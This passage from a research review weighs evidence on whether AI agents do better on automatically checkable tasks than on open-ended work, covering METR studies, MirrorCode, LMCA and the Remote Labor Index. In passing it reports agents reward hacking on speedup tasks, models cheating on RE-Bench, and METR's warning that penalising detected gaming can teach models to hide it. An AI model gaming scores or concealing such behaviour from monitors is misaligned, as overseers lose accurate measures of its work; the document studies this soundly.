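Srivastava and colleagues found no detectable benefit from telling agents to improve their product in this way, across 252 builds with three models. The confidence intervals were all at least 14 points wide, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

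### An improved agent on other benchmarks

Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark by keeping whatever changes raise its score. Testing the agent on other benchmarks can show whether it has improved more generally or only on the original tasks.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, automated this process and then ran such a test. One agent rewrote another's code, including how it searches for solutions and what it remembers, while the underlying language model stayed the same. After each rewrite, the new agent worked on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system kept the rewrite only if the average score on held-out data rose. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the average from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749.

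The improved agent also beat its original version on four benchmarks not used in the selection, and it matched or exceeded the human-developed agent on all four. Three resembled the selection tasks and covered programming contests, machine learning contests and research code. The fourth, on the numerical core of a weather model, was unlike any of the selection tasks. The gains were uneven, and an intermediate version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the benchmarks, including the weather task.

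This is good evidence that the gains did not depend on the original tasks, but all four of the other benchmarks also return an automatic score. One of the changes made the agent keep pursuing several approaches instead of always refining the current best. This kind of search should help wherever a program can compare solutions, but it might not help at all with a legal memo, where the agent cannot tell which draft is better.

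Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether improvements measured in isolation survive in use. Their agents sped up small programs for graphics chips, and the researchers then used these programs in the training of larger models to see how much of the speedup remained. By this measure, what they call reward hacking fell from about 21 of 38 test pairs (55%) to 12 (32%). If the pairs were independent, two equally good agents would differ by that much about 4% of the time. But each pair combines a program with a training run, and pairs that share a program are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. The measure also cannot distinguish gaming from honest fitting, because the speedup disappears in both cases.

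### Code that passes its tests

A solution that passes every hidden test may still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the original developer's tests in 38% of its attempts. METR researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

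Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. One of the four still got the main function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of them, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks from scratch. None of the four was acceptable without fixes, but a sample of four is weak evidence about the true rate, which could be as high as 50%. The projects also had unusually strict standards, and METR's staff reviewed the submissions rather than the projects' maintainers.

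METR hoped the comparison would help explain why experienced developers had taken 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025), even though they believed the tools had made them faster. Time spent repairing code that already passes its tests could account for part of the slowdown.

In a larger study that followed in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades bug fixes with automatic tests. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed those tests.

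The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

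Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions, but rejected others because the code broke something else or did not fix the original problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The AI scores were still only about half as high as the tests implied, so objections to final details don't explain the gap.

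The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a change after a first review, so the study cannot show how well the agents would have done with feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind current models, and most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. Maintainer acceptance seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only the leading model of each period, this difference shrank and was no longer significant. There is therefore good evidence of a gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance in 2025, but little evidence about whether it is closing.

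The maintainers did not know who had written the code, so distrust of AI cannot explain these rejections, though it may lead to more rejections in ordinary work. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automatic checks. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when an AI had written it. The largest drop was for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, where 146 people rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. These are stated preferences rather than real decisions, but they suggest that passing the tests does less to persuade reviewers to accept AI-written code than human-written code.

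### What a better checker can repair

Evaluators can prevent most successful gaming by keeping the test data and the scoring program away from the agent, but they still have to interpret its solutions. METR notes that telling a clever optimisation from a brittle trick can take specialist knowledge, and a fixed scoring rule can fail to distinguish them. METR also warns against punishing a model during training whenever a monitor detects gaming, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

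Hidden cases correct an inflated score, but they don't improve the work. The customer who ordered the drawing program learns that it fails on brackets but still has no program that can build one. More varied visible cases would help both the agent and the evaluator, but they can't include cases that haven't arisen yet.

Some unmeasured qualities are easy to add to a checker. In METR's 2025 comparison, 11 of the 15 submissions had faults in formatting or similar details, which standard tools can detect. Fourteen lacked adequate tests, which a program can partly detect by measuring how much of the code the tests run. But if this measurement counts towards the score, an agent can raise it by writing tests that run the code without checking anything useful.

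Other qualities need a person to spell them out. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours per task defining what they would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a list of the maintainer's requirements on matters such as style and the project's conventions. At $50 an hour, 40 hours of work costs $2,000 per task, and the grading still covers only what the maintainer can put into words.

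Additional checks can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change rather than to accept every valid solution. This was rare in METR's 2026 study, where maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue.

Reviewers' inconsistent standards are a harder limit. The maintainers in that study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. They were working on old issues without their usual automatic tools, so the true rate of disagreement may be lower. But when two decisions about the same change conflict, a checker can agree with only one of them.

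## Statistical studies of whether easy checking predicts AI success

Hidden tests and human reviews can reveal that a particular score was too high. To find out whether agents do better on easily checked tasks than on other tasks of the same length, researchers have to compare agents' success across many tasks and see which task properties correlate with it.

### Greenblatt's claim and two explanations

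In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little novel thinking. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's task suite, and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

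This estimate comes from a few very large projects. Two were software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. Greenblatt's agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. Nobody timed people on the same projects as a controlled comparison, so the factor of 20 is a rough judgment.

One explanation is that feedback makes these tasks easier. An agent can write tests, run them after every change and fix whatever fails, so a single mistake rarely ruins the project. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. Without checks, it gets all 100 right about 5% of the time. If tests reveal every failed step and the agent can retry each one once, it succeeds 91% of the time.

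The other explanation is that agents may be good at tasks that a program can score simply because they have trained on them so much. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so companies can apply it most easily to these tasks. METR gave this reason in August 2025 for expecting AI to do better on automatically graded tasks, and warned that people might therefore overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

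Greenblatt thinks both effects are real. Their relative size matters when using agents for other work. If feedback is the main reason, a company can get better results from an existing model by giving it a good checker. If practice is the main reason, an unfamiliar task will stay hard even with an excellent checker, until someone trains a model on similar tasks.

Easily checked projects also tend to be easy to divide. When a program has 2,000 tests, someone who knows little about the rest of the code can pick one failing test and make it pass. A large team of such people could finish a project that would take one engineer a year. An agent that finishes it may therefore be doing a few days' work many times over, which is impressive but different from managing a year-long project that can't be divided.

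### Rating METR's tasks on 25 factors

A 2026 statistical analysis tested Greenblatt's claim on METR's tasks. The analyst placed GPT-5.4 in each task's environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes or no. Some factors were about checking, such as whether the agent can measure its exact score any number of times. Others were about the work, such as whether it resembles the tasks companies train on, needs a new idea or splits into short pieces. A task counted as hill-climbable if it met this report's three conditions.

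The analyst could not simply compare success rates, because agents fail more often on longer tasks. Instead, the analyst compared each model's success on a task with the rate that its fitted time-horizon curve predicts for a task of that length:

residual = predicted success rate − actual success rate

A positive residual means that the task was harder for the model than expected for its length, and a negative one means that it was easier. For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, the curve predicts 80% success on a one-hour task and 25% on a 12-hour task. If the model succeeds half the time on both, the residuals are 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30 and 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. If Greenblatt is right, easily checked tasks should tend to have negative residuals.

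For each task, the analyst averaged the residuals of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The analyst left out METR's shortest tasks, which recent models nearly always pass, and then measured three things for each factor: its correlation with the residuals, the difference in average residual between tasks with and without it, and how well it predicted whether a task was easier or harder than expected.

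The result was mostly null. The three factors that the analyst had named in advance as the most promising all had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was the opposite of what was predicted. One factor was whether a task has a good proxy for the score and requires no new ideas, which is close to Greenblatt's claim without the restriction to software engineering. Another was whether an agent can hill-climb the task with known approaches, or the task is so routine that the agent doesn't need to hill-climb.

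In a wider set of factors, only one was significant in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of the three measures. That factor was whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows. Testing 25 unrelated factors at the 5% level produces at least one false positive about 72% of the time. The analyst corrected for this, but not for having three measures of each factor, so the borderline result deserves little weight. If the result is real, it supports the part of Greenblatt's claim about novel thinking rather than the part about easy checking.

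The analyst still believes that agents have an advantage on some kinds of software tasks. The analyst's best guess, from reading transcripts, is that agents do better when a task resembles their training tasks and when it is hill-climbable, though routine tasks may not need to be hill-climbable.

### Why the analysis may have missed an effect

The analyst's main explanation for the null result is that the data covered too narrow a range of work. Every task in the set was a software task that a program could grade. The set included no legal memos or research directions, so the study could not compare automatically graded work with other work.

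This is a good defence of the training explanation. If companies can train on anything with a checker, every task in the set benefits, so comparing the tasks with each other would not reveal the advantage. It is a weaker defence of the feedback explanation, because the tasks differ in how much an agent can check while it works. Some provide a scoring tool, while others hide the score until the end. If live feedback makes a large difference to tasks of this length, some of that difference should have appeared here.

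The length of the tasks may explain why it did not. In the example with 97% reliability per step, retrying failed steps raises success from 5% to 91% on a project with 100 steps. On a task with five steps, it raises success only from 86% to nearly 100%. Most of METR's tasks take people hours or less, while Greenblatt was writing about projects that take months or years.

The study also could not have detected a modest effect. If there were 160 tasks, half of them hill-climbable, and the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.3, the two groups' average residuals would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant after a correction for 25 tests. Errors in GPT-5.4's ratings would shrink the measured difference. If it misclassified 20% of the tasks in each group, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 6. The analyst spot-checked the ratings and found them reasonable,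 but some of the definitions were vague.

Errors in the human times also add noise. If METR lists a task at four hours and it actually takes people eight, a model with a four-hour horizon should pass 33% of the time rather than 50%, so the residual is wrong by 17 points. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A uniform change in the human times would matter little, because the fitted curve would shift with it, but errors that differ between tasks distort the residuals.

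The shape of the fitted curve is a less convincing explanation, because Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve made little difference for the strongest AIs, the kind the analyst used.

Evaluation gaming may have made hill-climbable tasks look harder than they are. A model that cheats on a task scores 0, even if it could have solved the task honestly, and the four models here may have gamed RE-Bench far more often than METR's other tasks, as o3 did.

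Averaging over models can hide an effect too. METR's published results for four RE-Bench tasks, all rated at eight hours, are a good example. With a slope of 1 for both models, the residuals are:

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted success | Actual success | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 38% | 25% | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 60% | 97% | −0.37 |

The tasks were somewhat harder than expected for one model and much easier for the next, and the average of −0.12 describes neither well. Both models had the same opportunities to check their work, so the checker alone can't explain the change. Opus 4.6 may have had more practice on similar tasks or made better use of the feedback, but four tasks are too few to tell.

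### METR's messiness ratings

METR had looked for a similar pattern in 2025. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors common in real work, such as whether the task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2026 null result, because the two analyses tested different things. The messiness score adds up 16 ratings, so errors in single ratings partly cancel, and it involves testing one hypothesis instead of 25. It also covers much more than feedback, so lower success on messy tasks doesn't show which of the 16 factors is responsible.

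The transcripts supported the feedback explanation more directly. Kwa and colleagues noticed that all the models were often unable to determine whether their solutions were correct without unit tests or a similar check. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while probing it sparingly. An agent can't hill-climb if it has to ration its checks, though inferring a function from a few values may be hard for other reasons.

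In contrast, a small test by Kwa and colleagues suggests that hand-graded tasks are no harder for AI than automatically graded tasks of the same length. They gave agents a handful of real issues from METR's internal software and had people grade the results. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers finished it in less than five minutes, but the models failed it in all 30 runs. An outside contractor who didn't know the codebase needed about an hour and a half. Across these issues, the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. The evidence is weak because the test covered few issues and used models from early 2025.

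The messiness study's most influential finding was that success improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If that holds more widely, AI performance on messy work trails its performance on tidy work by a fixed amount of time. For example, if the horizon on messy tasks is always a quarter of the horizon on tidy ones, and both double every seven months, messy tasks are 14 months behind.

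A fixed delay matters much less to a forecast than a slower trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated from o1's horizon of 39 minutes that AI would reach a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

However, the messier tasks in this comparison were not very messy. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors, while writing a good research paper might have 9 to 15. Similar trends on very tidy and slightly messy tasks are therefore weak evidence about research papers. Greenblatt's impression in 2026 was that agents' judgment was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks, which would mean the delay is growing.

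### The critics and METR's own caveats

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects that METR's benchmark consists entirely of precisely specified tasks that a program can check, and that none of them requires novel thoughts. The claim about checking is correct for the original suite, so a rising horizon can't show how fast AI is improving at work that nobody knows how to score. The same data also can't show that improvement on such work is slow.

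*How to game the METR plot* makes a more specific argument for the training explanation. METR published a description of every HCAST task, so a company could generate similar tasks or pay a vendor to make them. Many of the tasks in the 1.5 to 3.5 hour range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering, which companies want their models to improve at anyway. The argument shows that companies could raise their models' time horizons through targeted training, but it doesn't show that they did. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, but this doesn't rule out training on similar ones, which would be enough for the argument to hold.

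In a January 2026 note about the limits of time horizons, METR largely accepted that anything a program can grade can also become a training task. It is hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, because evaluators would need to make more realistic tasks than the companies make for training. In November 2026, METR added tasks that depend on judgment, and models remain weaker on these than on coding, according to Newsroom America.

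In the same note, horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models had poor perception. A simple version of either explanation doesn't account for this gap. A program can check many of these tasks, for instance by testing whether the right file is in the right folder at the end. Companies can train on them, and the agent can often look at the result. So an easy check doesn't make a task easy for AI if the model lacks a basic skill.

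### MirrorCode

The most striking results on easily checked work come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR. An agent has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. It has no internet access.

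A MirrorCode task is very easy to hill-climb because Epoch AI provides a tool that lets the agent run its code on the visible tests any number of times. The final score is pass/fail, and a solution passes only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and on average 34% of them are hidden from the agent.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on one rare case, so they don't count as solutions under the official rule. A score based on the fraction of tests passed would have been 99.95%.

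This is far better than performance on METR's other tasks would predict. Claude Opus 4.6, the model before this one, also rebuilt gotree, and its horizon on METR's suite is about 12 hours. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks of human work is 80 to 680 hours. With a slope of 1, the time-horizon formula gives Opus 4.6 a 2% to 13% chance of succeeding at a task that long. One program is a small sample, and Epoch AI estimated the human time rather than measuring it, but the gap is in line with Greenblatt's claim.

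When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, as The Decoder reported. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Anthropic and its competitors have since released stronger models.

METR has suggested two reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode than on its time-horizon suite. MirrorCode tasks provide a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and companies may already be training on similar tasks. METR left open whether one or both explanations are correct. MirrorCode results alone can't determine this, because all its tasks are software tasks with visible tests.

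There are other possible reasons. Rebuilding a program one failing test at a time is easy to divide into small jobs. Epoch AI also allows far more computing than most software benchmarks, which often stop an agent after $1 to $10. The models have probably also seen the source code of these open-source programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorised and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason, but it may have helped.

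### What data would separate the explanations

The feedback and training explanations agree about most of the tasks that people have studied. They disagree about tasks where an agent has one advantage without the other:

| Kind of task | If feedback is the reason | If training is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software with visible tests | high success | high success |
| Ordinary software with tests hidden until the end | low success | high success |
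| Software in a newly invented language, with visible tests | high success | low success |
| A legal memo or a choice of research direction | low success | low success |

For the second row, Greenblatt thinks agents are much better at tasks they can check themselves than at tasks only the company can check. He thinks this gap is much larger than the one between tasks only the company can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, feedback during the task matters more than training. But this is again an impression from different projects, and tasks that an agent can't check may be harder in other ways.

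An experiment could give every agent the same task, specification and example tests, but let some agents run their code without limit and others only ten times. If the second group succeeded much less often, that would support the feedback explanation. It would not be conclusive, because a model that has always trained with unlimited checks may have learned to depend on them. Testing human programmers under the same two conditions would help, since it would show how much the limit hurts people without that training.

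Part of the data for the third row already exists. Epoch AI's leaderboard has agents rebuild most programs once in a mainstream language, usually Go, and once in Ada, which has much less public code. The program and tests are the same, and only the amount of relevant training differs. If agents solve nearly as many programs in Ada as in Go, practice in a particular language can't matter much. The comparison would be weaker evidence about the effect of practice at rebuilding programs in general, because that would help in both languages. The published leaderboard score averages the two languages.

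The companies could run a better test, since they know what they train on. They could add one type of task to a model's training and leave out another that is equally easy to check, then measure success on both before and after. If success rises only on the type they added, practice is the better explanation.

None of these experiments would measure how much worse agents are at work without an automatic score. To measure that, researchers would have to include such work, have people grade it and find a way to predict how often an agent should succeed. The time a task takes a human may not predict this well enough. METR's January note mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes, and the note's author could not explain the result.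 If success is unrelated to task length, researchers have no curve from which to calculate a residual.

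## Evaluations of open-ended work by human judges

When no program can score a piece of work, experts can rate it, compare it with a professional's finished work, or check it against a rubric, a written list of requirements. An AI model can also grade the work while people check a sample of its grades. These evaluations are the most direct evidence on whether the gains on automatically scored tasks extend to other work.

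### Four ways to grade

A plain expert rating needs the least preparation, but each expert has a private scale, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. Comparing two results is easier because the expert only has to decide which is better, though the evaluator must first get a professional to do every task. A rubric replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. An AI grader makes any of these methods cheaper. Studies from earlier sections give an idea of the costs and of how well graders agree:

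| Method | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | an expert's time to study each result | maintainers accepted 68% of human-written changes their projects had already merged |
| Comparison with a professional's work | over an hour per comparison in GDPval, plus about seven hours of professional work per task | 71% between two experts |
| Rubric | several weeks to write and tens of hours to apply in PaperBench | 99.8% in MKA, on single factual requirements |
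| AI grader | about $66 per attempt in PaperBench | 66% with experts in GDPval |

Since random guessing would reach about 56% in GDPval, the experts got only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, (0.71 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.34. The AI grader got less than a quarter of the way. Adding graders helps. If r is the agreement between two single experts on this corrected scale, two separate panels of k experts should agree at roughly

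k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader's reliability is r = 0.34, the average score from three graders has a reliability of 0.61, and the average from eight has a reliability of 0.80. Eight experts would together spend more than eight hours grading one result, which is longer than the professional took to produce it. An average over hundreds of tasks needs fewer graders per task because random errors mostly cancel. Adding graders doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for polished formatting.

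Rubrics produce high agreement among graders by narrowing the question, so graders can agree perfectly on a legal memo that meets every listed requirement but gives bad advice. Evaluators usually measure how well AI graders agree with experts on ordinary results, but agreement may be much lower on results that an agent has revised many times to raise its score.

### METR's November 2026 update

The update by Kinniment and colleagues combines an extended set of time-horizon tasks with a few tasks that depend on judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon on the extended set keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

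METR cautions that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler considered an error of a factor of 2.3 for the older data. If all of the new suite's times were wrong by that much, a 40-hour horizon could be between 17 and 92 hours, which is only about four months of progress in either direction.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose the estimates are right for five-hour tasks, but 20-hour tasks are listed at 40 hours. If the horizon rose from 5 to 20 hours in 10.8 months, it would appear to have risen from 5 to 40. That is three doublings instead of two, so the doubling time would appear to be 3.6 months instead of 5.4. The opposite error is also possible. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and understate the growth, but could not test this without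 more data from METR.

In one of the judgment tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the designs useful. An agent gets very little feedback on such a task. It can check that the code runs, but someone has to build the evaluation, run several models on it and study the results to find out whether it is informative.

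A result of zero useful designs is stronger evidence when more designs were judged. Zero out of 20, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. METR's staff would presumably also reject some designs by experienced people, just as software maintainers rejected changes that their own projects had merged.

The models are also getting better at this. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". That rating could be right even if no design was useful, because the bar may be lower than usefulness, for example a competent first draft. But a scale of named grades shows only the direction of change, so nobody can use it to calculate a doubling time or tell whether the next grade is months or years away.

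METR acknowledges that it has few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

In a June evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Hill-climbable tasks don't test for this weakness because they come with a measure.

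By September, METR had a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. But METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from what it knew about earlier models and from information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR's own tests only supplemented this evidence.

### Scoring philosophical arguments

In its update, METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR has tested this kind of reasoning with a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), for instance when it evaluated Opus 5.5. A team at Redwood Research created LMCA to test how well models judge arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety.

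Experts in these fields often disagree about the right answer, but they can still judge individual arguments. For example, a text might claim that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today, and someone might object that nobody can know what future people will want. An expert can find this objection weak without accepting the claim. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, this skill matters because much of the work of reducing AI risk involves questions with little empirical evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, so people have to rely on argument.

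LMCA has 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the Pearson correlation between its ratings and the experts':

r = cov(m, e) / (s_m × s_e)

m stands for the model's ratings and e for the experts', cov is their covariance, and s_m and s_e are their standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings have an exact, increasing linear relationship, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Rating every argument two points too high does not lower a model's correlation.

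After counting one rating for each argument, 679 ratings remain, so at least 782 arguments, more than half, were rated by only one expert. The score therefore partly measures whether a model matches that person's opinion, which limits how high any model can score and complicates the comparison with people. Suppose the ratings of two experts correlate at 0.6 and differ only through independent errors around a shared view. A model that predicted the shared view perfectly would correlate with a single expert at √0.6, or 0.77, well above the typical expert's 0.6. It might still miss a good argument that most experts underrate.

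The experts had to rate each argument in LMCA only once, and a program can now compute a continuous score for any new model. A company with a similar dataset could train models on it. LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, which may be much easier than coming up with one.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. The score is the percentage of projects that meet this standard. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

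These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even with only 100 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% would be about 10 percentage points. But the index uses a threshold, so part of the rise could come from a modest improvement in work that was just short of professional quality in 2025.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), allow a rough comparison with the time horizon. They rose from 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27, in just over a year. In METR's formula with a slope of 1, the odds of success on a task of fixed length are proportional to the horizon, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the odds rise tenfold per year. The 21% success rate that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra achieved already corresponds to a tenfold rise in the odds. The starting figure is uncertain because it is small, but even if the best agent's true success rate in 2025 had been 5%, the odds would still have risen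 13-fold by the time of Fable 5.2.

On this measure, agents have improved at work graded by people at least about as fast as at automatically scored tasks. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the result. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose a research direction, because the client in a freelance project makes most of the decisions about what is worth making before the agent starts.

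### A growing gap or a delay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss whether AI could automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and point out that most evaluations of AI research automation use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their project CRUX, leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

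Benjamin Todd replies to this kind of argument in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026). He thinks people who make it confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to verify. He expects it to catch up because verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but take longer, and because skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to others.

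The first reason is plausible within limits. If an expert comparison takes an hour and costs $50, a company could buy 100,000 of them for $5 million. It could then train a model to imitate the experts and grade many more attempts, though agents might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. When the real outcome takes years, as with a research direction, spending more doesn't make it arrive sooner.

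Todd also expects that more efficient learning algorithms could speed this up, and that finding them is probably itself a verifiable task. If so, agents that are good only at hill climbing could still help produce models with better judgment. But the new algorithms would have to work well with the scarce and noisy feedback that open-ended work provides, and benchmarks might not measure whether they do.

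### Todd's examples

Todd's main evidence is a list of areas, including LMCA, where AI is improving even though people consider them unverifiable. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028. The improvement is real, but a model can match experts by predicting the consensus, so models may reach that level well before they reason as well as the best philosophers. Todd also cites a second evaluation from Redwood, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments. This is closer to real work because the model has to find something worth pointing out.

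Another example is a benchmark of research taste, the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The model designs experiments to optimise a given outcome, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular task. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power, so the benchmark measures taste by the compute saved. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. It measures how efficiently a model improves a given score, which is a valuable part of research taste, but it doesn't test whether the model can choose a worthwhile problem, because the evaluator has already chosen one.

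The legal example is stronger. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 could not complete any in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November, a large change in eight months. Todd adds that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Spending is a weaker measure of quality, since a firm may be buying quick drafts that its lawyers then correct.

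For writing, Todd relies mostly on what readers choose. Models have risen steadily in rankings based on side-by-side comparisons of creative writing, and in a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Preferences between short passages are weak evidence of whether a 300-page novel would be coherent. Todd also reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and that they bring in about 10% of revenue. These figures imply that such books earn, on average, about 44% as much as other books. That is a remarkable share for a category that barely sold in 2023, but sales don't measure literary quality, and some buyers may not have known that AI wrote part of the book.

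Todd quotes the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Four months later, Griffin said that agents were doing work in hours or days that had taken people with advanced degrees weeks or months. This is one person's impression, though Griffin has good reason to care whether the work is right. Todd explains that models used to make too many spreadsheet errors to be useful, but can now often produce a useful projection on the first attempt. Part of the improvement may therefore be in arithmetic, which can be checked, rather than in judgments such as what profit margin is sensible.

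The examples strongly suggest that progress is not confined to maths and coding, but they are less convincing as measures of judgment. Each scores only a part of judgment that experts have already rated, that an evaluator has fixed in advance, or that customers will pay for. Models could improve quickly on these parts and more slowly on the rest.

### Level and rate

Kapoor and Todd can both be right, because a gap can grow in one sense and stay the same in another. Suppose models have a horizon of 40 hours on automatically checked work and 10 hours on judged work, and the first doubles every 3.6 months. After a year, the gap depends on how fast the second grows:

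| | Checked work | Judged work | Difference | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 hours | 10 hours | 30 hours | 4 | 7 months |
| After a year, equal doubling times | 400 hours | 100 hours | 300 hours | 4 | 7 months |
| After a year, judged work doubles half as often | 400 hours | 32 hours | 370 hours | 13 | 13 months |

The delay is the time since models had the same horizon on checked work that they now have on judged work. If both horizons double at the same rate, the difference between them in hours grows tenfold, even though judged work is never more than seven months behind. The gap therefore seems to be widening when measured in hours, but about to close when measured as a delay. The delay matters most for forecasting when AI will be able to do a given piece of work.

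There is good evidence that models perform at a lower level on open-ended work than on checked tasks. Reviewers rejected the agents' papers, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and models scored arguments less well than people did, while time horizons on checked tasks reached a working week. OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

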